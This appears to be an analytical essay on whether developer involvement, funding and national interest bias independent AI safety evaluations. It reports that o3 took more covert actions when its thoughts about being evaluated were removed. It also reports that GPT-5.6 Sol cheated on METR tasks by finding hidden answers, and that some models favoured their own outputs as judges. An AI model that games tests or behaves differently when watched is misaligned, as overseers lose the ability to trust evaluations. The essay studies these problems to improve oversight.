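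Even the right version of a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing the model's thoughts about being evaluated raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who couldn't edit the reasoning might have reported the lower rates in good faith.

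Risk thresholds resemble the margin in a non-inferiority trial, because both determine which results count as acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the early planning of a risk assessment settles both how people measure success and how much risk they accept. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the company's models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote those thresholds, and METR used one of them when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the "Critical" level for self-improvement, so an evaluator can reach its own verdict and still depend on the developer's definition of danger.

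### One test with three results

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single reasonable scoring choice can change a result. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures (METR's usual rule), 71 hours when METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Even under the usual rule, the 95% interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, and with the cheating attempts excluded, it ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

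Each rule has some justification. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, so scoring the attempt as a failure seems fair. But METR also didn't learn whether the model could do the task honestly, which is a reason to exclude the attempt. And a model that can find and extract hidden answers has shown an ability that matters for safety, even if METR didn't set out to measure it.

The choice changes the conclusion. With a time horizon of 11.3 hours, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A time horizon of more than 270 hours would suggest an enormous increase in ability, although METR doesn't think its tasks can measure time horizons that long. METR published all three figures. If it had published only the 11.3 hours, it would have followed its normal method and made no factual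 error, but readers would not have known how much the result depended on that choice.

### Where the analogy with medicine weakens

Drug companies almost always want their drug to look good, whereas an AI developer may prefer a high or a low score, depending on the test. Suppose developer involvement raises scores by 10 points in half of all evaluations and lowers them by 10 points in the rest. The average shift would be zero, even though every score would be wrong by 10 points. To repeat the Cochrane review for AI, researchers would first have to work out which outcome each developer preferred, without looking at the results.

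AI models also change much faster than drugs. Researchers could test the same antidepressant for decades, whereas METR published reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol within 11 months. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the evaluator examined. By the time anyone showed that a report was biased, the model it covered might be obsolete. However, a second team can repeat an AI test on a saved copy of the model much more easily than a drug trial.

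Secrecy is also easier to justify in AI than in medicine, because some findings could help an attacker. A duty to publish everything, like the Health Effects Institute's, would therefore need exceptions. Someone other than the developer would have to read the full report and decide what is too dangerous to publish.

Finally, there are few outside evaluations to study. With a simple comparison of two groups, researchers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would need about

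$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.2^2}\approx 390$$

evaluations in each group, or 780 in total. The 75 system cards in the funding study cited at most 166 evaluations by outsiders. Since only a few organizations carried out many of these, researchers would also have trouble separating a developer's influence from an evaluator's own habits.

### Donors with their own views

An evaluator that takes nothing from developers still needs other funding. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They treat a developer's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. This distinction is sensible while a grant lasts, but less reassuring when the evaluator needs another grant.

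Donors can also affect findings without interfering in any evaluation. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how companies can shift a field by funding researchers who already hold favorable views and then leaving them alone. Donors who worry about AI catastrophes could have a similar effect, because they will probably fund evaluators who share their concerns and who look harder for signs of scheming than for evidence that a model is harmless. The reports as a whole could then be too alarming even if each one is honest.

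Some donors also have financial ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic and is helping to pay for inspections of AI labs. It is hard to predict which way such a tie would bias an evaluation, because a donor may care more about the risks than about the investment. No one appears to have measured how either kind of donor influence affects AI evaluations.

### Governments testing foreign models

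Government evaluators may favor their own country's companies. When CAISI, which the Commerce Department runs, reported in 2025 that American models had outperformed DeepSeek's, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates", according to Tom's Hardware.

CAISI tested a newer Chinese model in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the best American models, but DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as good as American models released two months earlier.

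CAISI took several steps that make its result more credible. It committed to a set of tests in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and included two tests with non-public questions. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from the choice of tests, and there is no sign that either side misreported its scores.

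CAISI's choices could still have favored American models. Its 2025 evaluation had found the biggest gaps in software engineering and hacking, so it had some idea where a Chinese model would do badly before it committed to the tests. It also weighted five subjects equally, so one hacking test counted as much as three mathematics tests combined. With simple averages, DeepSeek V4 trails Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by about 8 percentage points if the five subjects count equally, but by only about 5 if the nine tests do. CAISI has a decent defense of its weighting, though, because the mathematics tests barely distinguish between the models, which all scored at least 90% on them.

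CAISI has also published results that favor DeepSeek. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable American model, according to MeriTalk. In 2026, however, it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its American reference model on five of seven tests.

A second government can provide a check. AISI and CAISI worked together on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. But Britain is a close American ally, so an institute in a country with less at stake would be more convincing.

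### Whether evaluation mainly serves developers

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risks have a more basic objection. They argue that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because companies can keep building until an outsider shows that a model is dangerous. Since nobody has to act on a bad result, they say, evaluators mostly give developers free testing and an appearance of oversight. Kalkar and colleagues warn more mildly that evaluation on companies' terms reinforces "a narrow, developer-centered purpose".

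Defenders of evaluation reply that lawmakers can more easily require audits if organizations already know how to do them. Recent events offer some support. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Brundage and colleagues add that government tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

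Those fixes show that evaluation can make models safer, but they don't fully answer the objection, because a developer benefits from learning about a problem it can fix easily. An outside finding that stopped or delayed a release against the developer's wishes would be stronger evidence, but none of the five AI cases includes one.

This also makes it harder to predict how developers will behave. Companies may have tolerated critical reports partly because the reports had few consequences for them. If laws like Illinois's attach real consequences to an unfavorable audit, developers will have more reason to influence the result, and today's voluntary arrangements may look more independent than later ones.

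### The search for direct evidence

No published study appears to compare developer-linked and unlinked safety evaluations of the same model. The closest available evidence is a collection of about 102,000 public test results that *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used to study how people report AI evaluations. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection.

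When several parties had reported a score, their scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. Among 181 groups of results that came from more than one organization, 51.9% had differences that large. Neither figure shows whether developers' scores were higher, and some of the differences are probably due to chance. If a model can answer half of all questions of some type, and two teams each ask it 100 of them, the teams' scores will differ by more than 5 points over 40% of the time.

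Both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for 180 of the pairings. Comparing those scores would be a good start, but any gap would be hard to explain because the developers' reports gave none of the basic settings needed to rerun a test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* also compares how much detail developers and outsiders report, but not what they find.

Researchers have directly tested one narrow kind of involvement, which is using a developer's own model as a judge. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had a panel of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate whether AI agents behaved safely. When a judge came from the same company as the agent, the researchers replaced it with a DeepSeek model and compared the ratings. The share rated safe changed by at most 2 percentage points for the four models they checked, which could be chance. But in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025),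 each model ranked its own translations first. The models in that study also created the test material, which made the bias worse. The AURA-Eval panel, by contrast, had other judges to dilute any favoritism.

Developers could provide better evidence by having outsiders repeat their safety tests, but they seldom promise to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% for third-party replication because the company makes no explicit commitment to it.

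METR's lists of reports with and without company involvement can't show whether involvement biases evaluations, because the first covers only American models and the second only Chinese ones. No developer appears on both lists, so statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of involvement from differences between the developers. The three reports without involvement also date from February to June 2025, while those with involvement run from 2023 to 2026 and include work done on very different terms.
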